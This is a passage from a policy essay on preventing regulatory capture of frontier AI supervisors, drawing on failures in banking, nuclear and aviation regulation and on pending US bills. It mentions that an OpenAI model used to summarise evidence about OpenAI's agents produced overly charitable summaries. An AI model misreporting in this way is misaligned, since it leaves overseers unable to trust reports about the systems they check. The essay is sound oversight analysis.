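| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent verifiers | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to continuous supervision. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), but the act relies on outside organisations.

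The bills give less attention to the regulator itself. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July version of that bill established the official in charge in a single line of its definitions. The choice of department also matters. Thomas notes that the Commerce Department has traditionally promoted industry's interests, but doubts that another department would be much more independent now that the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies.

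The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. These auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat unless someone other than the developer controls their selection and pay.

### Wills's eight safeguards

Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* lists eight safeguards against capture. The earlier failures and the studies of supervisors support some of them much better than others.

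Wills proposes moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years. The best argument for rotation comes from SVB, where a new team found liquidity weaknesses that had probably existed for some time. But that team then hesitated to lower the bank's rating. Rotation alone also failed to prevent false audits in Gujarat.

Working away from the company's offices might stop supervisors from coming to see its staff as colleagues. But it would not have helped Carmen Segarra, whose own managers at the New York Fed opposed her finding about Goldman Sachs, and banks took more risk after their supervisors' field offices closed. AI supervisors may also need to do some tests at the developer's offices so that nobody has to copy a valuable model onto a government computer.

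A cooling-off period would make supervisors wait several years before joining a company they had overseen. None of the six failures clearly resulted from a government supervisor's hope of such a job. The closest example is the Lincoln auditor who later worked for Keating, but a rule for government staff would not have covered a private auditor. The study of patent examiners gives some support for a cooling-off period.

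The case for horizontal examinations is stronger. A Fed team that compared many banks noticed SVB's bond losses in June 2022, months before the bank's own supervisors acted on them. The NRC likewise suspected leaks at Davis-Besse because similar reactors had them. But supervisors can also use horizontal examinations as an excuse to wait. SVB's supervisors put off reviewing the bank's new stress-test assumptions until a horizontal examination the following year.

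Overlapping agencies make it harder for a company to win over everyone who oversees it. State and federal examiners were stricter when they worked jointly than when they alternated. But requiring several offices to agree delayed the enforcement action against SVB. Overlap is more useful when either agency can act alone but needs the other's consent to wait, as with the FDIC's role in delayed bank closures.

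The value of peer review depends on how much the reviewer checks. The colleges in Gujarat took their own readings, which probably helped make auditors more truthful. Fed staff in Washington, by contrast, gave the San Francisco Fed's supervision the top rating in 2022. Outside experts might have helped at Davis-Besse, where the NRC did not consult its advisory committee before agreeing to the delay.

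The other two safeguards are to hire people with varied views and to appoint a devil's advocate. With more specialists in how pilots react, the FAA might have questioned Boeing's assumptions about MCAS. At Davis-Besse, a devil's advocate could have kept arguing for a shutdown after the manager changed his question and the three objectors fell silent. But the New York Fed hired Segarra after Beim recommended independent-minded experts, and dismissed her within seven months. Neither safeguard is likely to achieve much if managers can punish people for disagreeing.

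None of the eight measures shifts the burden of proof or sets a deadline for action. They also do little to protect an agency from politicians, so it could adopt all eight and still wait too long to act.

### What is different about AI

Khan puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at about five. Supervisors can compare five companies, but a comparison will not reveal a fault that all five share. Five companies are also too few to estimate statistically how often a given warning sign leads to disaster. A cooling-off rule that covered every frontier developer would close off much of the private market for a supervisor's skills, which could make supervisors harder to hire.

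AI supervisors have no measure comparable to capital, which bank supervisors can use as a trigger even though banks have some influence over the figure. Khan notes that experts have not agreed on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, or of AI speeding up its own development. Under OpenAI's plan, the US centre would develop methods with the companies it measures. Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of which incidents companies must report was still not settled.

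Test results also depend on how thorough the testing is. In the scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the company's own tests put its model just below a danger threshold for hacking, but government specialists with better tools find that the model exceeds it. A developer could keep its results below a threshold by testing less thoroughly.

AI models change quickly, so an enforcement action that took as long as the one against SVB might concern a model the company had already replaced. A good rating also goes out of date faster, because a developer's next model may have dangerous abilities that its last one lacked. Supervisors who relaxed after a good result, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse, would have less time to correct the mistake.

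The pay gap is wider than it was in banking, where even thrifts regularly hired away experienced examiners. Thomas estimates good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year and doubts Congress would let civil servants earn that much. An industry-funded body could pay that, which is probably the best argument for having one. Thomas would also let developers lend staff to the committees that draft the body's rules, but those staff would return to companies bound by those rules.

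Developers can also argue that delay would harm the country. FirstEnergy made a smaller version of this argument when it warned of power shortages in Ohio. Khan observes that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the leading companies look like partners the government needs rather than companies it should regulate. A supervisor would struggle to check whether a few weeks' delay would help a foreign rival, and might have to answer to a president who wanted the model released.

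Finally, supervisors may need AI to read the evidence. When METR investigated OpenAI's agents, it relied on an OpenAI model to do this, and some of the model's summaries were too charitable. Supervisors could use a rival developer's model instead, but the rival has its own commercial interests and its model may have similar faults. Checking a random sample of the summaries by hand would show how far to trust them.

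### A request for six weeks

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model with strong hacking skills until its monitoring software catches 95 percent of staged attempts at misuse. Ten days before the planned release of such a model, the software catches only 80 percent. The developer wants to release the model on time and asks for six weeks to fix the software, saying that a rival is about to release a similar model.

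If criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a week and the software performs as it did in the test, 200 will succeed each week instead of 50. Over six weeks, that is 900 extra successful attempts.

A supervisor with full discretion could ask which attempts the software misses. If nearly all the missed attempts were harmless, she could allow the release. Otherwise, she could limit it to a few trusted customers or refuse it. This approach fits the decision to the facts better than a rigid rule would. But most of the facts come from the company, and the release goes ahead unless she acts. If the software catches only 88 percent after six weeks, the company will probably ask for more time. By then customers will rely on the model, so withdrawing it will be harder than refusing the release at the start.

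A fixed trigger would block the release at any score below 95 percent, whatever the company said about its rival, even if the score were 94.9 percent or the missed attempts were harmless. The company would also have a reason to remove the hardest attempts from the test, much as SVB changed an assumption in its model to get back within its risk limit. If the trigger enforced only the company's own promise, the company could promise 75 percent next time. To prevent both, a regulator would need to set a minimum standard and run the test itself.

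If a rule put the burden of proof on the developer, the company could not release the model until it showed that the model was safe enough. It could prove that the missed attempts were harmless, or finish fixing the software first. Doubt would then count against release, whereas at Davis-Besse it counted in favour of letting the reactor run. Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said that developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

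A deferential supervisor could still accept weak proof of safety. Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe, but its own employees judged much of the evidence. A deadline can also reverse the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's plan, if the testers ran out of time, the company could release the model without having proved it safe.

The law could combine these approaches by banning the release but letting the supervisor grant a single six-week exception. She would have to give written reasons and get another agency's agreement, as supervisors must when they delay closing a bank. If the software still fell short after six weeks, access to the model would end automatically. The exception would allow up to 900 extra successful attempts, so it would suit only models whose potential harms are limited, not one that might help someone make a biological weapon.

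### Rules, liability and disclosure as alternatives

If supervisors' discretion invites capture, lawmakers could rely on clear rules, liability or disclosure instead. Outsiders can often check whether a company has broken a clear rule. The judges who decide liability have not spent years working with the company. Disclosure lets researchers, journalists and rivals search for faults that a friendly supervisor might overlook.

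Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that pays for harm has a reason to assess the risk carefully, while a verifier that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat results support this criticism of verifiers. But insurers would struggle to set a price without an agreed measure of risk, and a cap on payouts would give them little reason to worry about losses above it. The FSLIC insured deposits at thrifts and still let insolvent thrifts gamble, although its officials, unlike an insurer's shareholders, were not risking their own money.

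Supporters of supervision reply that companies can game these alternatives more easily and that governments are slower to update them. Wills expects rigid rules for AI to become outdated quickly. Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide which parts of the report to withhold. An auditor would check only whether the developer had followed that framework. Liability usually applies after the harm, and a large disaster could cost more than the company responsible could pay.

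The banking cases only partly support this reply. The Bank Board's accounting hid how many thrifts were insolvent, and SVB failed without crossing a capital threshold. But SVB's supervisors could see far more than its capital ratio and still did not act in time. A company that talks a supervisor out of a finding may also leave outsiders none of the evidence that gaming a published rule can produce.

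Khan suggests that developers file a complete, confidential version of each safety report with a regulator, who can then check what the public version leaves out. A similar rule could require supervisors to publish each exception they grant, with their reasons, once the information is no longer sensitive. That would make leniency easier to detect, though developers might become more guarded with supervisors.
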